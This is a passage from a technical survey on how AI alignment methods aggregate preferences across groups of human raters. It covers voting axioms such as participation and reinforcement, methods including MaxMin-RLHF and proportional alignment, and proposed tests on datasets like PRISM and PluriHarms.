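The raters in a pool are rarely a representative sample of the people the system serves. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters who represent the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect, for instance by recruiting a set number from each part of the population. If the data already exist, the developer can only correct the balance with weights. In the Arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, English prompts had ten times as many votes as Chinese ones, which reflects who visits the site rather than who uses language models.

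Large groups also outvote small ones. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained a single reward model on two groups of simulated raters with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for the first group and fell to 42%, worse than guessing, for the second.

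Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a developer who can afford human judgements on only some comparisons and fills in the rest with an AI's guesses about each person. They prove that choosing the comparisons that maximise average accuracy can leave one group very badly represented, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum. If the groups don't overlap, there are always weights, equal within each group, under which at least one best choice meets every minimum.

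None of this settles how large the weights should be. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, weighting by population, weighting groups equally and protecting the worst-off group express different moral priorities. If one group has 9 million people and another 90,000, equal group weights give each member of the smaller group 100 times as much influence. Equal group weighting also requires someone to draw up the list of groups, and splitting one group into two doubles its total weight.

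### How averaging punishes mild supporters

To weight groups equally, a developer usually averages the scores within each group and then adds the averages. Suppose group 1 has one member, who values A 0.9 more than B, and the members of group 2 value B 0.5 more than A on average. A wins by 0.4. A second person then joins group 1 and values A 0.05 more than B. Group 1's average lead for A drops to 0.475, which is less than group 2's average lead of 0.5 for B, so B wins and the newcomer would have done better to stay out.

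In general, if a group of $n$ people has an average lead of $m$ for A and a newcomer has a lead of $d$, the average changes by

$$\frac{nm + d}{n+1} - m = \frac{d - m}{n+1}.$$

A newcomer who favors A therefore weakens A's support whenever they are less enthusiastic than the existing members. With a sum, any positive $d$ would help A.

It might seem that rankings would prevent this, because they don't record enthusiasm. With two options they do, since every supporter of A then counts fully. With three, the Borda count brings the problem back:

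| Group | Rankings | Average Borda points: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before | 1 A > C > B | 2, 0, 1 |
| 1, after | 1 A > C > B; 1 A > B > C | 2, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 B > C > A; 2 B > A > C | 0.4, 2, 0.6 |

Before the newcomer joins, A has 2.4 points, B has 2 and C has 1.6. Afterwards, A still has 2.4, but B has 2.5 and wins. The newcomer ranked A first but couldn't raise A's average because the group's existing member had already given A the maximum.

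Equal group weights also violate reinforcement, even its weaker form, population-consistency. In both examples, the existing pool and the newcomer, treated as a pool of one, each select A, but the merged pool selects B. Merging is safe only if the two pools have no groups in common, because then each group's average stays the same and the developer just adds more averages to the sum.

The best remedy is to fix each person's weight in advance. If group 1 has 1,000 members today, each member might get a weight of 1/1,000, as would anyone who joins later. Newcomers then add to a sum, and both guarantees hold again, as long as the pools being merged use the same weights and raters judge every option. But a group's total influence grows with its membership until the developer recalculates the weights. A recalculation can change the winner in the way described above, so a promise to raters holds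 only until the next recalculation.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Instead of adding the group averages, Chakraborty and colleagues maximise the lowest of them. If $r_g$ is the reward model of group $g$, their method looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r_g(x)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu),$$

where the last term is the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy $\mu$. The method doesn't require group labels, but it does need to know which judgements come from the same rater. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. During training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

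In one test with simulated raters, the resulting model's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained in the usual way, with ten times as many raters from the first group, won 55% and 45% of the time. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers, so the test is evidence that the algorithm works but not that real people form such clearly separated groups.

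Joining can still hurt. Suppose the two groups value the responses as follows:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, one member | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Newcomer to group 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Group 1, both members | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| Group 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

At first the lower value is 0.6 for A and 0.55 for B, so the rule selects A. After the newcomer joins, B's lower value rises to 0.725 while A's stays at 0.6, so the rule selects B, even though the newcomer prefers A. If the rule can mix the two responses and the penalty is negligible, the probability of A falls from 54% to 33%.

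The problem arises because the newcomer is also fairly happy with B, not because their support for A is mild, since they value A more than the existing member does. This raises group 1's average for B, so group 1 no longer needs protection from B and the rule protects group 2 instead. A newcomer who disliked B would have helped group 1 more, which gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike their second choice.

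The rule also compares reward levels across groups, which Bradley–Terry scores don't determine. If we add 0.3 to both of group 1's original values, they become 1.2 and 0.85, and the rule switches from A to B without any new information. A developer needs to choose a common zero point, such as each group's reward under the starting model, and people will probably disagree about the choice.

The no-show paradox disappears if we treat each rater as a separate group and break ties in a fixed order. If a newcomer had lost by joining, the old outcome would have been better for the newcomer and at least as good for the worst-off of the others, so the rule would have kept it. However, treating each rater as a group also lets one unhappy person decide the outcome for thousands of others.

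Other methods compromise between averaging and the minimum rule. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adjusts each group's weight during training according to how well the model has served that group so far. This improved results for the worst-off group by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most configurations it reduced overall alignment less than the minimum rule did. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise found that adaptive weights gave the fairest results on multiple-choice survey questions. Such a design doesn't guarantee participation or reinforcement, because a newcomer's ratings can change the weight of their whole group.

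Setting a welfare floor for each person is safer. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare among the models that keep every rater above a floor, such as what the rater would get if the model chose at random. They show that the solution is an ordinary weighted sum with extra weight for the raters who would otherwise fall below their floors.

If the floors don't depend on who else is in the pool, this rule meets both requirements. Suppose a newcomer prefers the old outcome to the new one. The old outcome then clears the newcomer's floor, because the new one does, and it gives everyone else at least as high a total, so the rule would have kept it. An outcome that is best in two pools also clears every floor in the merged pool and still has the highest total. The argument fails for floors on group averages, because a satisfied newcomer can raise the average above the floor, as in the table.

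Individual floors can leave the rule with no solution, because a new rater's floor may be impossible to meet together with the existing ones. They also lower average welfare. In an analysis of 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that standard training left some people worse off than random choices would have. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, mostly because of a small number of raters.

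### Averages, sums and the penalty for moving

Averaging can hurt a newcomer even when there is only one group and everyone agrees, because a penalty keeps the trained model close to its reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and the penalty $\tau$ is 0.5 ($\beta = 2$ in the formula for the trained policy). The table gives the resulting probability of response A.

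| Pool | Training on the mean reward | Training on the summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| One rater who values A 0.9 more than B | 86% | 86% |
| The same rater and a second who values A 0.05 more | 72% | 87% |
| 100 raters who each value A 0.05 more | 52% | Over 99.99% |

With the mean, adding the second rater lowers the probability of the response they prefer by 14 percentage points. In a pool of 100 people who each value A 0.9 more than the alternative, the same newcomer would still lower it, but by only about 0.2 points.

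Summing the rewards and keeping the penalty fixed solves this, because the penalty then acts like one more set of points that doesn't change when someone joins. But the policy moves further from the reference as the pool grows, and 100 nearly indifferent people are enough to make A almost certain. Developers use the penalty to keep small differences in reward from changing the policy this much.

The mean satisfies population-consistency for policies but violates participation, and the sum does the reverse. If two pools produce the same policy under the mean, their average rewards differ between responses by the same amounts, and merging the pools doesn't change those amounts. Under the sum, a pool of one rater with a lead of 0.9 for A gives A 86%, but merging two such pools gives it 97%. A developer can divide the sum by a fixed number, such as last year's pool size. Until that number is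 recalculated, joining still can't hurt a rater, and the policy drifts more slowly as the pool changes.

Standard training behaves like the mean. If one rater picks A over B 99% of the time, and an equally active newcomer picks A 55% of the time, the share of choices for A falls from 99% to 77%. The probability of A falls by the same amount in a policy that follows the fitted Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raters in this situation always gain by exaggerating the strength of their preferences.

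### Giving each opinion its share

Except for random dictatorship, the rules so far can let a narrow majority decide nearly every response. If 51% of raters prefer A and 49% prefer B, both a reward model with a light penalty and a maximal lottery produce A nearly all the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes *population-proportional alignment*, in which the probability of each response matches the share of raters who like it best. It groups people by their favourite response, so nobody has to label the groups.

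Random dictatorship achieves the goal exactly, but it requires people's first choices, which comparisons don't always reveal. For example, two raters with the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A split one to one on every pair, and so do two raters with B > A > C and C > A > B. The comparison data are identical, even though B is nobody's first choice in the first case and one rater's first choice in the second.

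Comparisons do give an upper limit. Anyone who ranks A first prefers it to every other option, so the share of such raters can't exceed the share who prefer A to B, or to C. Let $u_x$ be the smallest share of raters who prefer $x$ to any one rival. The method sets

$$\pi(x) = \frac{u_x}{\sum_y u_y}.$$

In the five-rater profile, 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so $u_A = 0.6$. B's limit is 0.4, and C's is zero because everyone prefers B to C. The policy gives A 60% and B 40%, which are the shares of raters who rank them first.

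Kim and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving an option up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: the policy favours an option that everyone prefers to another.
- Proportionality: each option gets at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the share of raters who rank it first. Here $\alpha$ is at least $1/\sum_y u_y$, which the developer can compute from the data.
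- Bounded manipulation: if a share $w$ of the pool has the same favourite, those raters can't push its probability above $(w+1)/2$ by lying.

Standard RLHF and Nash learning satisfy neither of the last two. However, the proportionality guarantee can be weak. With $M$ options, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every pool, so with 20 options some raters might get only a tenth of their proportional share.

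Proportionality also rules out always choosing the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually concentrates the policy on options with a high $u_x$, until at the extreme the policy becomes maximin. They tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. At the proportional end, the policy's choice beat a random film 60% of the time, and every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. At the other end, the win rate was 78%, about the same as for RLHF and Nash learning, but all three gave some people's favourites no share. In a test on a small language model, with GPT-4.1 simulating the raters, the method had a clear advantage over standard preference training when the groups differed in preferred style and a slight one when they differed in expertise.

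The method pays for proportionality with the guarantees about a changing pool. Here are two pools of ten raters:

| Pool | Rankings | Probability of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 A > C > B; 3 C > B > A; 1 B > A > C | 60%, 10%, 30% |
| 2 | 6 A > B > C; 1 B > C > A; 3 C > A > B | 60%, 10%, 30% |
| Merged | All 20 | 52%, 20%, 28% |

Both pools select the same policy, which equals the true shares of first choices in each pool. The merged pool has the same shares, but B's probability doubles, which violates population-consistency. This happens because each option's strongest rival differs between the pools. B does worst against C in pool 1 and against A in pool 2. Merging averages out these bad results, and B benefits most.

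Joining can also leave a rater worse off. If an eleventh rater with the ranking A > B > C joins pool 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 58%, 17% and 25%. Joining makes both the newcomer's favourite and their last choice less likely, so they are worse off only if they value B at less than a quarter of the way from C to A. Random dictatorship would have raised A to 64%.

### Different answers for different groups

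A chatbot with user accounts may not need to weigh groups against each other. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes how to train one policy that can give different groups different lotteries. For every group on a list fixed in advance, the algorithm ensures that no single lottery would be much better for the group's members, on average, than what the policy gives them. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the best single lottery for the worst-served group was worth 1.08 times as much to that group as what the policy gave it. With Nash learning, the ratio was 1.28.

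If the groups don't overlap, the developer can solve for each one separately, and newcomers to one group can't affect another. Overlapping groups remain linked, because someone who belongs to two of them still receives only one lottery. The possible error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of its members who gave feedback, so a small group gains little when other groups grow. This approach can't help with decisions that everyone must share, such as which posts a forum removes.

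### Replacing the jury as values change

The methods above take a pool and produce one policy, which the developer has to retrain when the pool changes. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a pipeline that avoids most of the retraining. It first learns a few basic reward functions from a large dataset. Each rater's personal reward model is a weighted combination of these functions, so it is defined by only a few weights. For each response, a language model writes several candidates, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

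When the population changes, the developer asks new people a few questions and fits their weights while keeping the basic functions fixed. Newcomers therefore can't alter the ballots the system predicts for anyone else, as they can in pooled models of individual raters. But if the new population cares about something that none of the original functions captures, new weights can't express it.

The voting rule then determines which guarantees hold. Freedman uses instant runoff by default because near-copies of a candidate don't affect the result, and language models tend to write clusters of similar answers. But instant runoff violates both participation and population-consistency, as the earlier examples showed. Since the voting rule is a separate component, a developer could instead use the Borda count, which would satisfy both criteria for the predicted ballots. The developer would then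 have to remove near-copies from the list of candidates.

The pipeline can also drop old jurors. In the *sliding-window* version, each period adds $N$ new jurors, and the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ periods. Freedman proves a limit on how far this jury's values can be from the current population's. The limit is the sum of three errors: mistakes in fitting the jurors' weights, the chance error of a finite sample, and staleness. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per period, staleness adds at most

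$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, a window of 5 periods adds up to 0.04 and a window of 21 adds up to 0.2. A longer window also includes more jurors, which reduces chance error, so the best length depends on how quickly values change.

Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with moral weights written by hand. Four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the jury mixed centuries. A change in the pool may make the choice of voting rule matter more. At least two centuries clearly agreed on a winner on only one of the three questions, so the experiment offers little evidence about whether groups that agree on a winner still choose it when combined.

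A sliding window also removes raters who never chose to leave. Even with the Borda count, joining protects a rater's interests only until their ratings drop out of the window, so a developer who invites feedback under such a system should say how long it will count.

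## Testing a system on its own raters

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often trained reward models violate participation or reinforcement. To find out, a developer has to fit the system to different sets of raters and compare the results, which requires data that record who made each judgement.

### The joining test

The joining test checks whether a rater's data make the model worse by that rater's own standards.

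1. Set aside about a fifth of each rater's judgements and never train on them.
2. Fit the model to everyone's remaining judgements.
3. Fit it again without the data of one rater or cohort.
4. Score both models on the judgements set aside from that rater or cohort, for example by the average Bradley–Terry penalty.
5. Repeat this for other raters or cohorts, and count those for whom the model trained with their data scores worse.

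Step 1 is essential because training on a newcomer's judgements guarantees that the system fits those judgements at least as well as it did before they joined. Only judgements left out of training can reveal a failure. Setting aside whole prompts is best, since two comparisons of answers to the same prompt often share an answer.

The judgements set aside should also cover pairs the rater would not normally see. In an earlier example, a newcomer who compared only B and C made their favourite, A, lose. Testing only this rater's preference between B and C would not reveal that harm. The developer can add a few questions about randomly drawn pairs, or show raters the top response under each model and ask which they prefer.

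A cohort of raters with similar tastes gives a clearer signal than a single rater. Dai and Fleisig cite work in which around 10% of raters had to coordinate to change a learned model's output substantially. But a cohort's average can hide members who ended up worse off, so the developer should also score members individually.

Raters also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe someone who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that 5% repetition adds about 5% to the cost. Developers can use the repeats to estimate roughly how accurately any model could predict a rater.

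### The merging test

The merging test checks whether a model fitted to all groups keeps the preferences on which the separate groups agree.

1. Fit a separate model to each group of raters.
2. Draw a list of pairs of responses, including some responses outside the training data.
3. Keep the pairs on which every group's model puts the same response ahead by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. Fit one model to the merged data and count the kept pairs on which it puts the other response ahead.

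The developer should report how many pairs remain after step 3. If the groups agree on only 30 pairs out of 5,000, finding no reversals among those 30 is weak evidence of consistency. Raising the tolerance or adding more groups removes more accidental agreements but leaves fewer pairs to test.

### Separating failures from training noise

Two fits to identical data give different models, because a random seed sets the network's initial weights or the order of the training examples. Even if a rater's data had no effect, the rater would come out "worse off" in the joining test about half the time. The developer therefore needs to refit the model to the same data with several new seeds to measure how large a change noise alone produces.

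The amount of data matters too, since removing anyone's judgements leaves less to learn from. As a further control, the developer can remove the same number of judgements from randomly chosen outsiders.

For the merging test, the control shuffles all the raters into random pools of the same sizes as the real groups and runs the test again. Models fitted to small groups are noisy, so some pairs pass the tolerance by luck and the merged model then corrects them. Random pools produce just as many lucky agreements but have no systematic difference in taste. The shuffle must move whole raters rather than single judgements, so that each person stays in one pool. The probability that the real groups produce more reversals than all of 20 random splits by chance is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%.

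In an invented example of the joining test, a company has 200 teams of 15 raters. For each team, it fits four models with fresh seeds: two to everyone's data, one without the team, and one without 15 random raters from other teams. It decides in advance to count a rise of more than 0.02 in the average penalty on the team's held-back judgements as a "clear loss".

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Teams with any loss | Teams with a clear loss |
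|---|---|---|
| Adding the team's own data | 88 of 200 (44%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |
| Adding the random outsiders' data | 96 of 200 (48%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Same data, new seed | 100 of 200 (50%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The figure of 44% is lower than the 50% that noise produces, so most teams probably gained by joining. The clear losses are more worrying because they are more than twice as common when a team's own data are added as when only the seed changes. The outsiders' row suggests that the amount of data is not the reason.

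To put a confidence interval on the difference, the company has to allow for the fact that both comparisons involve the same teams. Suppose 3 teams had a clear loss in both comparisons, 23 only when their own data went in, and 7 only when the seed changed. The difference is (23 − 7)/200 = 8 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{23 + 7 - \frac{(23-7)^2}{200}} \approx 0.027.$$

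The 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 5.3 points, or roughly 3% to 13% of teams. It is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the teams as independent although their models share nearly all their training data. About 10 of the 26 clear losses are probably false alarms, so the company should refit the model for those 26 teams with new seeds and see which losses recur.

### From axioms to violation rates

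Bachmann and colleagues propose reporting such results as rates. Machine-learning systems are complex and partly random, so it is unreasonable to demand that an axiom hold without exception, and even some simple, well-established voting rules satisfy basic properties only most of the time. For participation, they would collect a test set of inputs with the stated preferences of every stakeholder, remove one stakeholder at a time, and record how often the requirement holds. If $P$ is the full list of stated preferences and $P_{-i}$ is the list without stakeholder $i$, the violation rate is

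$$\frac{\text{number of cases where } f(X, P_{-i}) \succ_i^X f(X, P)}{\text{number of cases tested}},$$

where each case is one input $X$ and one stakeholder $i$.

They warn that the measure depends heavily on the test set and say the field needs meaningful benchmarks. Suppose a system violates participation in 1% of cases on uncontroversial prompts and 12% on contested ones. If a tenth of the test prompts are contested, the overall rate is 2.1%, but if half are, it is 6.5%. A company could halve its published rate by adding uncontroversial prompts. Two systems' rates are comparable only on the same test set, and a single system's rate is most useful when the test prompts resemble those it receives in practice.

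Because a system that ignores preferences never violates participation, the developer should also report how often a stakeholder's preferences improved the output for them.

Bachmann and colleagues also suggest comparing the system's output when it uses everyone's preferences with its output when it uses none. If all the stakeholders prefer the output that uses none, their input has made things worse for everyone. They propose this as a check on unanimity and similar axioms, but it would also detect the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each rater gained by joining but both preferred the outcome when neither joined. They have not yet tried any of these measures on a real system.

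### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

The invented example takes 800 fits, which is practical for a small reward model but not for a large one. Some systems don't need retraining. If a chatbot reads its stakeholders' preferences as part of its input, the developer can delete one stakeholder's text and rerun the same question several times to average out the randomness.

For trained models, *influence functions* estimate how the fit would change if some of the data were missing. Let $g$ be the gradient of a rater's training loss at the fitted parameters, $h$ the gradient of their loss on the held-back judgements, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of everyone else's loss. Removing the rater's data changes their held-back loss by approximately

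$$h^\top H^{-1} g.$$

A negative value means the model would predict this rater better without their data. If the developer scored the rater's training judgements instead, $h$ would equal $g$ and the expression could not be negative at a proper minimum, which restates the guarantee from fitting.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies influence functions to reward models and stresses that the results depend on the validation set (the judgements used to measure the loss). For instance, a validation set that favours concise answers can expose training examples that reward length. For the joining test, the validation set has to be the rater's own held-back judgements, because a shared set would measure whether their data helped people in general.

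The estimates still take so much computation that *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) could test them on only one small dataset. A version that needs less computation, which measures how similar the gradients are, was better at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones, which the joining test is meant to detect. Influence functions also assume a small change to the data, so they may be inaccurate for a large cohort. It seems best to use them for screening, then retrain for the raters with the worst estimates and for a random sample of the others, to estimate how many failures the screening missed.

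Another shortcut is to freeze the network and refit only its last layer. This is fast enough to repeat for every rater, and a small penalty on large weights ensures a single best solution, so the random seed no longer affects the result. The frozen layers must come from a model that wasn't trained on the preference data, or the "absent" rater will still have influenced them. A bigger drawback is that the shortcut can produce failures that the full model doesn't have, because the last layer computes a weighted sum of features, and such rewards can violate even unanimity.

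### Tracing a failure to its cause

When a failure recurs, the developer can look for the cause by changing one part of the pipeline at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| Average over several new seeds | Training noise |
| Give each group the same share of the comparisons for every pair | Uneven assignment |
| Keep each person's old weight when others join | Weights that depend on the pool |
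| Let each response have its own score | A reward model that is too restricted |
| Collect complete ballots and use the Borda count | The rule |

Assignment is a good thing to test after noise, because uneven data are so common. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with three types of rater whose majority preferences form a cycle, and shows that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons are in the dataset. The developer can even out the data by discarding comparisons, but this also leaves less data, so a fair control discards the same number at random.

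The effect of restricting the reward model is easy to overlook. The same judgements can pass the test when the reward is a table of scores but fail it when the reward is a linear function of a language model's internal features. Halpern and colleagues make this point about unanimity.

To investigate such cases further, the developer could use the smallest-corrections method of Nasipuri and colleagues and require the corrected reward to respect, by a chosen margin, every preference that all the groups share. If the corrections are zero, some linear reward already respects all these shared preferences, so the problem is how the developer fitted the reward, not the features. Corrections above zero are harder to interpret, because the margin may be too large for any linear reward to meet.

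### What studies of changing pools have found

In the best-known recent figure, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Their data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance in random selections of that rater's ratings, and counted raters with high ratios as inconsistent. They then repeatedly drew panels of five from all raters, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half. They called a prompt harmful if a majority of the panel rated it above 50, and compared the results from the three groups.

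Keeping only the consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The figure of 18.6% appears to be the sum, 28 of 150, but filtering out the inconsistent half changes only 17 labels, or 11.3%. Under majority voting, the whole pool's label must match one half's label wherever the two halves disagree, so 28 is probably the number of prompts on which they disagree. Similarly, the reported shift of 13.2 points in mean ratings is the gap between the halves. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall mean by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

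These results are good evidence that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not of a no-show paradox or a failure of reinforcement, because majority voting between two labels satisfies both participation and reinforcement. The inconsistent raters were more lenient on average. If a label changes to "harmful" when they leave, their votes had been keeping the label they preferred, as participation requires.

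Chance may account for some of the changes. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random halves, and Li and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 will have a majority for the opposite label more than a quarter of the time.

A high ratio also probably does not always mean unreliable judgement. The prompts range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater who judges severity and ignores the theme would have a ratio near 1, the value Ghafouri and colleagues associate with weak or absent preferences. Filtering may therefore remove sincere raters with lenient views. The study did not retrain a reward model and leaves open whether filtering would improve one.

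*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* looks at how winners vary on Arena. Its method, NashEval, learns a separate lottery over AI models for each kind of prompt. The researchers also divided 17,480 votes on 15 models by type of prompt, computed a maximal lottery for each subgroup, and measured the distance between lotteries on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no model in common).

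The lotteries for prompts with and without code were 0.9 apart. Splitting the votes by both code and mathematics gave three subgroups with enough data, each with a different winner. But the lottery was the same for prompts that tested instruction-following and prompts that didn't.

These subgroups divide the votes by question rather than by rater, so one visitor may have voted in several. Khalaf and colleagues' division of Arena votes by language is closer to a division by people. Reinforcement applies only where subgroups agree, so different winners don't violate it. The instruction-following split is more promising because both subgroups selected the same lottery, and the votes for each pair were uneven enough that merging could in principle change the result. The paper states population-consistency as an advantage of maximal lotteries but does not test it on these votes.

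Some of the variation is probably noise. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so there are about 166 votes per pair. If 8% of these are about mathematics, as in the full dataset, each pair has about 13 mathematics votes, and the typical chance error in a margin is about 0.28. The researchers also counted pairs without votes as ties. Maximal lotteries can magnify such errors, as in the earlier example with English and Spanish speakers.

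Nasipuri and colleagues come closest to a direct test by counting violations of unanimous and majority preferences. A system that reverses a unanimous preference fails the merging test in which each rater is a separate pool, provided that the model fitted to each rater alone gets the order right. But their main result combines both kinds of violation, and reversing a majority preference does not necessarily violate reinforcement.

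### Data for a first test

PluriHarms is convenient for a first test because every rater judged every prompt, so uneven assignment can't be the cause of a failure. Its 150 prompts form 11,175 pairs, and a developer could fit a model to predict which prompt in a pair is more harmful. However, the raters judged users' requests, not a model's answers, so their ratings don't directly show which answers people want.

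PRISM is closer to ordinary preference training. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a survey of the person's background and values, so a tester can remove one rater, one country or one age group. The dataset also includes UK and US samples that roughly match each country's census, and these samples are natural pools for a merging test.

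An average participant held about five conversations, which provide at most 32 pairs of opening answers. If the tester sets aside one conversation for scoring, it provides only six pairs for that person, so the joining test will work better with cohorts than with individuals.

Participants also wrote their own prompts, so different groups may have asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues found that zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations on controversial subjects but not in unguided ones. A country whose participants chose controversial subjects more often would therefore rank it higher, even if everyone had the same tastes. A tester should compare groups on similar prompts. Some exist, such as a cluster of questions about whether God exists, which came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

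Kirk and colleagues studied what happens when different people choose the model, though they did not test either axiom. They drew panels of raters, selected the model that each panel rated highest on average, and measured how much the wider population liked it. Panels drawn from one group tended to select models that suited people outside that group less well. For example, panels of 100 American men served the American sample worse than representative panels of the same size.

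In one exception to this pattern, panels of 100 white Americans served the population as a whole slightly better than representative panels did, but served non-white Americans worse. Panel size was fixed in both comparisons, so including one person meant excluding another. To test participation on the same data, a researcher would keep the original panel, add the missing group, and check whether the newcomers prefer the model that the larger panel selects.
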